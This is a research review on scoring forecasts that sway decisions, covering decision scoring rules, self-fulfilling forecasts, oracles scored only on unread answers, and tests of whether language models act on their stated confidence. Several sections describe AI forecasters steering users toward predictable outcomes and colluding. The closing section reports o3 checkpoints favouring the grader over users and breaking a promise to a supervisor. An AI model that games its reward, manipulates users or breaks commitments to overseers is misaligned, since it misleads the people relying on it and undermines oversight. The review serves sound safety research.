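Some options are also too dangerous to take even with a small probability. A hospital can't promise to give one patient in a thousand a treatment it expects to be fatal, and forecasters might not believe such a promise.

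Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method with simple learning agents in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022). The agents drew colored balls from two urns and reported how likely each urn was to be the type the user wanted. When the user chose the higher-rated urn 90% of the time and weighted the scores, the agents learned to report nearly correct probabilities. The user did somewhat worse than a user who always chose the better urn.

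When the user always chose the higher-rated urn, a single agent still learned to report accurately in most runs. In others, it learned to give one urn too low a forecast after drawing a favorable ball from the other. The market rewarded agents for improving on earlier forecasts, so the agent gained more if the user chose the urn it had drawn from. These results suggest that training may not find a profitable manipulation, but these agents adjusted only a few weights, and a more capable system could search more widely.

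### Paying for the result

A user who doesn't want to take bad options can instead give the forecaster a share of the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) studies an expert who recommends an option and forecasts its outcome, and a user who always follows the recommendation.

For the two repairs, it is enough to subtract 1 from the Brier score whenever the chosen repair works. With report x, outcome y and true probability p, the expected loss is then

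(x − p)² + p(1 − p) − p = (x − p)² − p²

The best strategy is to recommend the repair with the highest p and report x = p. An honest expert expects a loss of −0.36 from recommending A and −0.01 from recommending B. The impossibility result doesn't apply to this rule because it favors success over failure and so isn't symmetric. But the bonus has to be large enough. With a bonus of 0.2, the expected losses would be 0.12 for A and 0.07 for B, so the expert would still recommend B.

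Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as selling the expert shares in the user's project. In this example, each share pays 1 if the repair works, and the price rises from zero as the expert buys more. An expert who believes A has a 60% chance of working keeps buying until the price reaches 0.60. The purchase reveals the expert's forecast, and owning shares gives the expert a reason to recommend the best repair. The prices must be the same whichever option the expert recommends.

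When there are more than two possible results, the user can learn the best option and its expected value this way, but not the rest of the forecast. Suppose a project can earn $0, $5 million or $10 million, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. An expert who instead reports 40%, 20% and 40% gets the same expected score, because both forecasts average $5 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any rule that always rewards the best recommendation has this limit, apart from some extreme cases. If a rule also rewarded accuracy about the spread of results, an expert could prefer a predictable project to one that was slightly better on average.

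Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a user who consults several experts shouldn't let them bet against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that users often can't specify how much they value each outcome. The user only needs to value the outcome that occurs. But paying the expert for results also rewards options that only look successful, so a repair that deletes the failing tests might earn the same bonus as one that fixes the program.

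### Recovering the full forecast for the chosen option

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that a user can get more than the expected value if the options are known to differ enough. Their score, written as a loss, is

decision loss + Δ × strictly proper score

Both parts must lie between 0 and 1, and the expected decision losses of any two options must differ by more than Δ. The proper score then cannot outweigh the best option's advantage, so the forecaster does best by leading the user to that option and honestly reporting all its outcome probabilities.

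Suppose a risky project earns $0 or $10 million with equal probability, and a safe one always earns $4 million. If the loss falls linearly from 1 for earning nothing to 0 for earning $10 million, the expected loss is 0.5 for the risky project and 0.6 for the safe one. The forecaster's total is this loss plus a weighted proper score, here half the sum of the squared errors over the three possible results. An honest forecaster expects a proper score of 0.25 on the risky project and 0 on the safe one. If the score has a weight of 0.09, the expected totals are about 0.52 and 0.60, so the forecaster favors the risky project, as the user would want. If the weight is 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.600, and the forecaster favors the safe project.

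This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer, whose rules must work even when two options are almost equally good. If the user overestimates the gap between the options, steering can raise the user's expected loss by at most Δ, because the proper part can't favor one option over another by more than that. But a small Δ gives only a weak incentive for accuracy. With Δ = 0.01, a forecaster that wrongly moves ten percentage points of probability from one result to another expects to lose only 0.0001.

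The theorem also requires that the user always take the option that is best according to the forecast, and that the forecast affect the outcome only through that choice. Nothing else may influence both the choice and the outcome. The score must have an upper limit, which rules out the log score. Even when all the conditions hold, the forecasts for rejected options can be false.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for predictability directly. The forecaster in the repair example prefers B only because the unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), is smaller for B. If the user can apply the chosen option to n similar cases and it works in a share m of them, the forecaster's loss can be

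(m − x)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The average of this loss is (x − p)², which is zero for an honest forecast of either option. The method needs at least two outcomes for the chosen option. It also leaves the forecaster indifferent about which option the user takes, so even a tiny outside stake could determine its advice.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

A second forecaster can cancel the unavoidable part when there is only one outcome. In Hudson's method, both forecasters report on every option, and each one's loss is its own score minus the other's. If they report x₁ and x₂ for the option taken, the first forecaster's expected loss is

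(x₁ − p)² − (x₂ − p)²

The term p(1 − p) cancels. Steering the user to a more predictable option would improve both scores equally, so neither forecaster would gain on the other.

The user also needs a rule for disagreements, such as believing the more favorable forecast for each option and then taking the option that looks best. Suppose both forecasters believe repair A has a 60% chance of working, but both report 5% for A and 10% for B. The user tries B, and both have a relative loss of zero. This joint lie is unstable because either forecaster could gain by switching to an honest 60% for A. The user would then try A, and the honest forecaster would expect to beat the other by (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30.

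Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the user takes the best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. No symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this unless it makes one forecaster's gain the other's loss. Unlike paying for results, this method doesn't require the score to reflect what the user values.

Forecasts for rejected options can still be wrong. If both forecasters report 60% for A, one can report anything below 60% for B without giving the other a way to gain. The user can strengthen the incentive for honesty by sometimes choosing at random among options that look acceptable. Hudson shows that this makes honest forecasts strictly best for those options, so the user never has to risk a disastrous one.

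### What the experiments tested

Hudson tested the method on an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose actions that looked better. Models trained on their own log score learned to steer the user toward predictable actions. Their forecasts became more accurate for the actions taken but much less accurate across all actions, and the user's results stopped improving. When models were trained on the relative score instead, both kinds of accuracy improved and the user's results kept getting better.

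A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate the user. Training them on the relative score reduced the manipulation, and worked best when the two forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. That version reduced manipulation faster and more completely than preventing the model from learning how its forecasts affected the user's choice.

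The experiments show that the relative score can work in training, but they are a limited test of competition. Hudson deliberately let the models learn from their effect on the user, which ordinary training on past data wouldn't do. In one version, the competitor was an exact copy making identical forecasts, and the training signal was almost the same as if the model's influence on the choice had been ignored. None of the experiments used two separately developed forecasters with different information.

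### Shared errors, collusion and private knowledge

Hudson's proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If both wrongly believe that repair A has a 5% chance of working, the user tries B and never discovers the mistake. A user who sometimes tried the lower-rated repair would eventually discover it. Two copies of one model are likely to share such errors.

Collusion can't improve both forecasters' scores, because one's gain is the other's loss. But if they agree to understate A, each still has a relative loss of zero, as when both are honest. Even a small benefit to both from B could therefore make the agreement worthwhile if each trusts the other to keep it. Hudson considers groups of forecasters that coordinate to improve their scores, but not groups with a stake outside the score.

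A forecaster with private knowledge can gain by misreporting, even without collusion. Suppose one forecaster knows that A has a 60% chance of success and B a 10% chance, while the other believes the chances are 50% and 55%. If both report what they believe, the user tries A, and the better-informed forecaster expects to win by (0.5 − 0.6)², or 0.01. If the better-informed forecaster instead reports 50% for A, the user tries B because of the other forecaster's mistaken 55%. The better-informed forecaster then expects to win by (0.55 − 0.1)², or about 0.20, while the user's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. Hudson lists forecasters with different information as a problem for future work.

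## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome be scored honestly?

A forecast can affect its outcome even if it doesn't compare options. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If a navigation app predicts heavy traffic on a road, drivers may avoid it and leave it clear. Such forecasts are called performative because publishing them changes the probability of the outcome they predict.

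Let f(x) be the probability of an event after a forecaster publishes the forecast x. A performative forecast is correct if it is true once published, so that f(x) = x. Such an x is called a fixed point of f.

### None, one or several correct forecasts

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which would otherwise always happen. A forecast of 90% therefore makes the true chance 0%, while a forecast of 10% makes it 100%.

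The problem is the sudden change at 50%. If f is continuous, there is always a correct forecast, because the graph of f must meet the line y = x somewhere between 0 and 1. If officials responded gradually, so that f(x) = 1 − x, a forecast of 50% would be correct.

There can also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run. After a forecast of x, the chance is

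f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The newspaper would be correct whether it forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, so accuracy can't determine which forecast it should publish.

### Why a proper score favors predictable outcomes

Suppose that f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x. The only correct forecast is 50%, but the expected Brier score is

(x − f(x))² + f(x)(1 − f(x)) = 0.25 − 0.2(x − 0.5)²

The correct forecast therefore has the highest expected loss of any report, 0.25. Reporting 0% makes the event's probability 20%, and reporting 100% makes it 80%. Both forecasts are off by 20 points, but their expected loss is 0.20. Although the Brier score is strictly proper, here it rewards the forecaster for making the outcome easier to predict.

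The first term on the left is the loss from a wrong report, and the second is the loss that even a correct forecast would have. A forecaster normally can't change the second term, but here it can, so a small misreport can improve its expected score, just as it can for a forecaster with a stake in the decision. A correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can have the best expected Brier score only if small changes in the report don't affect the outcome, or if the correct forecast is 50%. Even a correct forecast of 50% can be the worst report, as it is in this example.

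The same problem affects every strictly proper rule. For any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response f for which that probability is the only correct forecast but another report has a better expected score. In their construction, publishing almost any forecast moves the event's probability close to that forecast. The forecaster can therefore choose almost freely which probability to bring about, and some probabilities have a lower unavoidable loss than others. They also prove that, under mild conditions, if a smooth response is drawn at random, the chance that a correct forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best report is zero.

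For the bank run, the Brier score favors an alarming forecast:

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 30% | 24.6% | 0.188 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Reporting a 100% chance of a bank run minimizes the expected loss, so a developer who rewarded the system for the Brier scores of its published forecasts would be rewarding it for announcing a run.

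### How far the best report is from the truth

How wrong the best report is depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. We can measure the influence by the slope f′(x), which is 0.1 if raising the forecast by ten points raises the event's probability by one point. Under the Brier score, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

x − f(x) = f′(x)(x − ½)

The error is the influence times the report's distance from 50%, so it can't exceed half the influence. With an influence of 0.1, the report is off by at most 5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar limit for smooth proper scoring rules in general. With the log score, the error in this case is at most about 2.2 points.

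Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solves the case in which the event's probability p drifts toward the forecast, so that f(x) = p + α(x − p). The correct forecast is p, but if α is below one half, the best report under the Brier score is

p + α(p − ½)/(1 − 2α)

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.2, the forecaster reports 76.7% and the event's probability becomes 71.3%. If α is above one half, the best report is always 0 or 1. The largest possible error is 25 points, when α is one half. Beyond that the error shrinks, because the forecast comes closer to making itself true.

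Chan also considers forecasts that push the probability back toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because victory looks certain. If the original chance of winning is 80%, publishing 80% lowers it to 69%. The best report under the Brier score is 68%, which leaves the chance at 76%, so the forecaster now understates the chance instead of exaggerating it. Chan counts any departure from the original 80% as a misreport. That standard is questionable here, because publishing 80% makes it wrong. The correct performative forecast, which matches the chance that results from publishing it, is about 73%.

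Oesterheld and colleagues measured the errors for events with five outcomes by generating 1,000 random linear responses and finding the best Brier report for 948 of them. The average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence (a correlation of 0.31) and when the correct forecast was further from equal probabilities (0.41). These figures are a poor guide to real forecasts, because in many of the random cases the forecast influenced events far more than most published predictions do.

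### Choosing a different score

Since the error depends on the score, a better score might remove it. Let g(x) = S(x, 0) − S(x, 1), which is how much less the forecaster loses if the event happens. For any smooth proper rule, a best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

x − f(x) = f′(x) g(x)/g′(x)

Here g(x) measures the benefit of making the event more likely, and g′(x) measures how steeply the rule penalizes a misreport. To keep the error below ε for every response with a slope of at most L, g′(x)/g(x) must be at least L/ε, so g can be an exponential function.

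In the example with f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, choosing g(x) = e^(60x) limits the error to one percentage point. The best report is 52.5%, which makes the event's probability 51.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such a rule exists for any yes-or-no event, whatever the limits on the slope and the error.

The rule would be hard to use. A small error near two thirds is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half, so a model trained on it might learn very little about events whose probability is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule that keeps errors this small has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential rule also gives the forecaster an incentive to make the event more likely, because g is always positive. Among the three correct forecasts for the bank run, it favors 90%. Its mirror image favors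 10%, but a user would have to know in advance which outcome to encourage.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The forecaster can move between reports that would score equally well if true, while the outcome becomes more predictable in response. The proof constructs such a response for every rule, but the minimum error it guarantees is small, about 1.3% of the influence when the influence is weak.

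Chan considers adding an audit whose expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and the original probability. In the drift example, a penalty equal to the squared distance cuts the exaggeration from 6.7 points to 2.5. No finite penalty removes the exaggeration completely while the forecaster is also scored by a rule like the Brier score. Paying the forecaster a fixed fee instead of a score, and keeping the audit, makes the original probability the best report. But the auditor must be more likely to catch larger misreports, which requires some knowledge of the true probability. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

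### Forecasting each response separately

Boeken and colleagues instead ask for a forecast of the outcome under each possible decision. The epidemic forecaster can't state one correct probability of an outbreak, but can say that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. Both statements remain true after publication, whatever officials decide. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures under several future pollution scenarios.

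This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. If some people also stay home because they read the forecast, a forecast conditional only on official policy may still change its own outcome, so the forecaster would have to condition on people's behavior too. Boeken and colleagues prove that these two requirements are necessary as well as sufficient if we know only which variables affect which. If either fails, some system with the same pattern of causes has no correct conditional forecast.

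Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not get the best score. In the previous section, a forecaster could gain by lying about an option that the user then rejected. Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster may also gain by lying about the option the user chooses. Suppose an outbreak has a 50% chance without distancing and a 10% chance with it. Officials impose distancing only if the forecast puts the risk with distancing at 20% or more, because a lower figure doesn't alarm them. If a forecaster honestly reports 10%, officials do nothing, and the honest forecast of 50% without distancing has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20%, officials act, and the expected score is (0.2 − 0.1)² + 0.09 = 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

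Their impossibility theorem extends this to every ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition. If nothing restricts how the user responds to forecasts, such a rule can't guarantee a correct forecast, even for the response the user makes. The theorem doesn't rule out designing scores for a user known to take the best option, or scoring two forecasters against each other.

Another way around the theorem is to score only the error, which Boeken and colleagues estimate from several outcomes, as in the choice between repairs. This works for other performative forecasts too, provided that a correct one exists. With f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, the expected loss becomes

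(x − f(x))² = 0.16(x − 0.5)²

which is zero only at the correct forecast of 50%. The outcomes must arise under the same forecast and have the same probability. That may be possible for a forecast published in many similar towns, but not for a national election. If several forecasts are correct, as for the bank run, the method doesn't favor any of them.

### Learning without a reward for influence

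Training with an ordinary proper score doesn't have to reward a forecaster for influencing the outcome. Suppose a developer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens, and uses that frequency as the next forecast. If a forecast of x makes the event happen with probability f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, a first forecast of 90% leads to 74%, then 64.4%, then 58.6%, approaching 50%. The correct forecast is 50% because it produces a matching frequency. At each step, the developer picks the forecast that would score best against the last observed frequency, ignoring that the new forecast will change the frequency.

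Oesterheld and colleagues show that training by small adjustments can work the same way. After each outcome, training moves the forecast toward whatever would have scored better on that outcome, without accounting for the fact that a different forecast might have changed the outcome. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak enough, forecasts that start near a correct one converge to it.

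Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect. A method that publishes different forecasts and reinforces those that score best also reinforces any influence on the outcome that improves the score, so in this example it would learn to report 0% or 100%. Choosing between training methods by the scores of their published forecasts can bring back the same incentive. Training on questions whose outcomes are already settled, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this incentive because no answer can change those outcomes.

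Removing the reward for influence doesn't make the forecaster choose a good outcome. In the bank example, repeated updating moves the forecast to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. In the epidemic example, which has no correct forecast, repeated updating makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever.

### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence outcomes through its answers. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Occasionally, at random, the developer hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system scores it once the outcome is known. The rest of the time, the developer doesn't score the answer and shuts the oracle down before anyone reads it.

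The oracle is scored only on answers nobody reads, so it does best to report the probability of the outcome if its answer goes unread. The answer can't change that probability, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents this argument as a causal diagram, in which the world where people read the answer has no effect on the score.

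A forecast that is accurate when nobody reads it can be wrong when people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. A company earned its usual profit if nobody read the prediction, and 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the prediction if someone did. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For a company that usually earned 6, it learned to predict 6, but publishing that number raised the profit to 7.8. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

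For a warning, this can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want predictions about future risks to prevent themselves from coming true. In the epidemic example, the oracle would forecast an outbreak, officials would act, and the outbreak wouldn't happen. The paper also describes a version in which answers go unread only in the system's model of the world, so nobody has to withhold real answers. The forecast then depends on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads the answers.

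Armstrong and O'Rourke's design has several practical limits:

- **Scoring.** The automated system must be able to judge a hidden answer. To ask whether a treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody sees the forecast.
- **Repeated questions.** If people ask a second oracle after losing the first one's answer, the first will predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.
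- **Data.** The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the developer hides 1% of them, 100 questions produce one training example on average.

Their other design limits the oracle to a short list of answers that are safe to read, and scores it on what happens after people read its answer. This makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate its users, but its forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the stock most likely to rise, investors may buy that stock and push up its price.

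### A predictor with no stake in its effects

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts the restriction on training, because people are meant to read and use the predictor's answers. The predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow from a fixed dataset and initial beliefs. Before training, a separate process labels most texts in the data as claims that someone made, and only measurements, completed computations and proofs as facts. The predictor should then learn to judge whether a claim is true instead of imitating the people who make it.

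The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. Developers may penalize the predictor for departing from the target probabilities, but they may not reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on the effects its answers have once deployed. If they later observe those effects, they may add them to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

The predictor can still forecast its own influence. In the bank example, someone could ask for the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes a forecast of 30%, and an accurate predictor would answer 24.6%. A separate program uses such answers to look for a forecast that would remain true after publication. If it finds several, it chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm. For the bank, that rule would select 10%. If no forecast would remain true,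 the program looks for the one with the smallest error, which is still 50 points in the epidemic example. The program also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the target probabilities themselves don't favor particular consequences. If we swap future outcomes in a way that leaves the initial beliefs unchanged, the target probabilities stay the same. In one example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the forecast influences the direction. If a predictor with this symmetry steers the number toward 5, it must steer it equally toward −5 when the number starts on the other side of zero. Such a predictor can still steer the number toward zero.

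Training never reaches the target exactly, so their main theorem concerns imperfect predictors. It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it with the safety check still raises the odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit. The theorem then states that

chance of ending with a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

We group randomly initialized predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

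The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a safety check on a mental-health chatbot fails on 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each failure had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real errors may be far from independent, since a predictor that generally underestimates psychological harm could fail on all these messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because nothing in training favors dangerous predictors. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

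The argument also assumes that deploying the target probabilities with the safety check would be safe. It measures danger by those same probabilities, so it can miss a hazard that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes, or several predictors that influence one another.

The paper argues for a design but does not report a built system. It lists requirements for labeling the data but does not give a complete algorithm. It also leaves open how to confirm that a real training process meets the formal version of consequence-invariance, which would be difficult to test from the predictor's answers alone.

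Bengio and colleagues reply to several objections. One is that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors might learn to make the world more predictable. They answer that it would get no reward for this, because its training data are fixed and developers don't select versions by their errors after deployment. Another is that a predictor might develop a hidden goal by accident. They reply that pursuing the goal would take the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, an argument that again depends on C and R being small. A third is that the predictor's answers might not reflect what it has learned. They design it to reason through explicit statements and assign each one a probability, but they concede that this only partly solves the problem, because some of what it has learned may never appear in those statements.

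## How can we check whether a model reports what it acts on?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster that tries to minimize its expected score. People whose pay depends on their Brier score have a reason to minimize it. A language model answering benchmark questions isn't paid, and its answers depend on its training, which may not have involved the score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which asks models for an answer and the probability that it is right, describes the Brier score as "directly aligning incentives with honest uncertainty reporting". But the benchmark only prompts the models and doesn't train them, so the score affects only their ranking.

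A good Brier score shows that a model's stated probabilities are accurate, but not that the model acts on them. A model might give accurate probabilities of disease when a doctor asks but base its treatment advice on something else. A bad score doesn't show that the model is dishonest, because a model can report what it believes and be wrong.

### Naming a rule is not training on it

Training on a scoring rule makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models with proper scoring rules to teach them to state their confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets its training loss by averaging over users with different thresholds. With equal weight on every threshold, the loss is the Brier score of the stated confidence, plus 1 if the answer is wrong. Averaging avoids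 the instability that came from training with a separate threshold for each question.

Describing a rule in the prompt changes only the text the model reads. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested how such a rule affects 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Written as losses, the rule was 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 1 − t for abstaining, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above t. When t was 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

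Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold t. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much the same in ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong one. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, yet the models still answered almost everything. The researchers then decided when each model should answer by applying the best threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this reduced every model's average loss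 at penalties of 10 or more. The models' reports therefore contained useful information that the models didn't act on. But the stated confidences were far too high, and every model would have done better still by never answering.

Other results point to a closer link between confidence and action. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence influences whether a model abstains. Moon cites an earlier test in which four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them did worse than if they had always abstained. But confidence can be closely linked to action without being accurate. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the choice to answer or abstain accounted for about 35% of the variation in Gemma 3's stated confidence on one set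 of factual questions, while correctness accounted for 0.2%.

### Comparing reports with actions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, propose two tests that need only a model's reports, its actions and the true outcomes. They ask the model for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so neither answer can influence the other. They don't assume any particular losses for the model, because nobody knows what a language model prefers.

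One test looks for information that the model used but didn't report. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of a disease, and 30 of them have it. It diagnoses the disease in 20 of the 100. If the report contains everything the model knows about the patients' chances, about 6 of those 20 should have the disease. If 15 do, the model can tell these patients apart in ways its report doesn't show. In general, for action a, report p and true state θ, the test checks whether

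P(a | p, θ) = P(a | p)

The other test checks whether actions shift in a steady direction as the stated probability rises. If a missed disease costs 4 and a false diagnosis costs 1, the expected saving from diagnosing it is 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1, which rises with p. Other losses give a different line, but a straight line never changes direction. As p rises, the model should therefore become steadily more likely to choose one of any two actions over the other. (With three or more actions, this assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of the others.)

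Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants. The heart and diabetes cases came from patient data, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models built by a pediatric expert. For each setting they used 200 cases, repeated five times, and let the model diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the test for unreported information. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each action from the stated probability, then added the true state and recorded how much the prediction's log score improved:

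| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

GPT-5 came closer to passing in every setting when it reasoned more. But the sizes are uncertain. For Llama on colic, the improvement was only 0.6%, but a direct estimate of the unreported information was the highest of the 16.

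A failure also doesn't imply deceit. A model that believes the probability is 26% for one patient and 34% for another, but rounds both to 30%, will fail if it makes different decisions for them. Random variation can also cause a failure, because the belief behind the decision may differ from the one behind the report. Repeated answers to the same question typically varied by about 10 percentage points.

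Yamin and colleagues also added the patient's details to both predictions, in case the models had other reasons for their decisions. Knowing the true state still improved the prediction of the model's action in 12 of the 16 combinations, which they interpret as further inconsistency. But the models saw only the patient's details, so anyone who knew exactly how a model responds to those details would learn nothing more about its action from the true state. The remaining improvement probably reflects the limits of the prediction method.

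The models did better on the test for a steady direction. In comparisons between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out, only Llama on diabetes showed clear reversals. Comparisons involving deferral had more reversals, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none in any setting.

In a revised version of the paper, the researchers prove that no stricter test of this kind is possible. If data satisfy both the first condition and a more general version of the condition about direction, an agent with the reported beliefs and some set of preferences could have produced exactly those data.

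They also tried naming a scoring rule in the prompt. When the prompt named squared error, the reports of GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed by about as much as they varied between repeated answers. Llama's changed by 22 points, about twice its usual variation. Absolute error is a more revealing test, because a forecaster who minimizes it should round every probability to 0 or 1. GPT-5 with high reasoning changed its reports by only about 6 points under that rule, so it wasn't minimizing absolute error unless nearly all its probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. The prompt also asked for its "best probability estimate", which may have affected the reports more than the rule did.

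### How much data it takes to detect exaggeration

If a model exaggerates its chance of success, the outcomes will eventually show it. Lovén and colleagues prove that detecting an exaggeration of size Δ takes a number of outcomes proportional to 1/Δ², unless the reports are close to 0% or 100%. To keep the chance of each kind of mistake (accusing an honest agent or clearing an exaggerating one) below ε, it is enough to have

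K = 2 log(1/ε)/Δ²

independent outcomes. The table uses ε = 5%. Its last column gives an approximate direct calculation for an agent that always reports 90%, which needs fewer outcomes than the general formula.

| True success rate | Exaggeration | Enough for any report | Needed for a report of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 150 | 39 |
| 80% | 10 points | 600 | 133 |
| 85% | 5 points | 2,400 | 470 |
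| 89% | 1 point | 60,000 | 10,200 |

Claims of certainty are easier to check, because a single failure disproves them. If an agent claims a 100% chance of success but succeeds 90% of the time, it has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29 tasks.

Success rates alone can never show that the calibrated agent reports 91% both for changes with an 85% chance of working and for changes with a 97% chance. The test for unreported information could show this if the agent treated the two kinds of change differently, for example by running extra checks only on the changes less likely to work.

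### Does training create other aims?

Outcomes can show that a model's reports are too high but not why. The model may be honestly overconfident, or it may have learned to give whatever answers earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, for example during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader.

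The researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. If each copy then tends to use the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of users'. The documents gave graders and users opposite preferences because a model might otherwise adopt the grader's style on the assumption that users like it too.

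The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions more often sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

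Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

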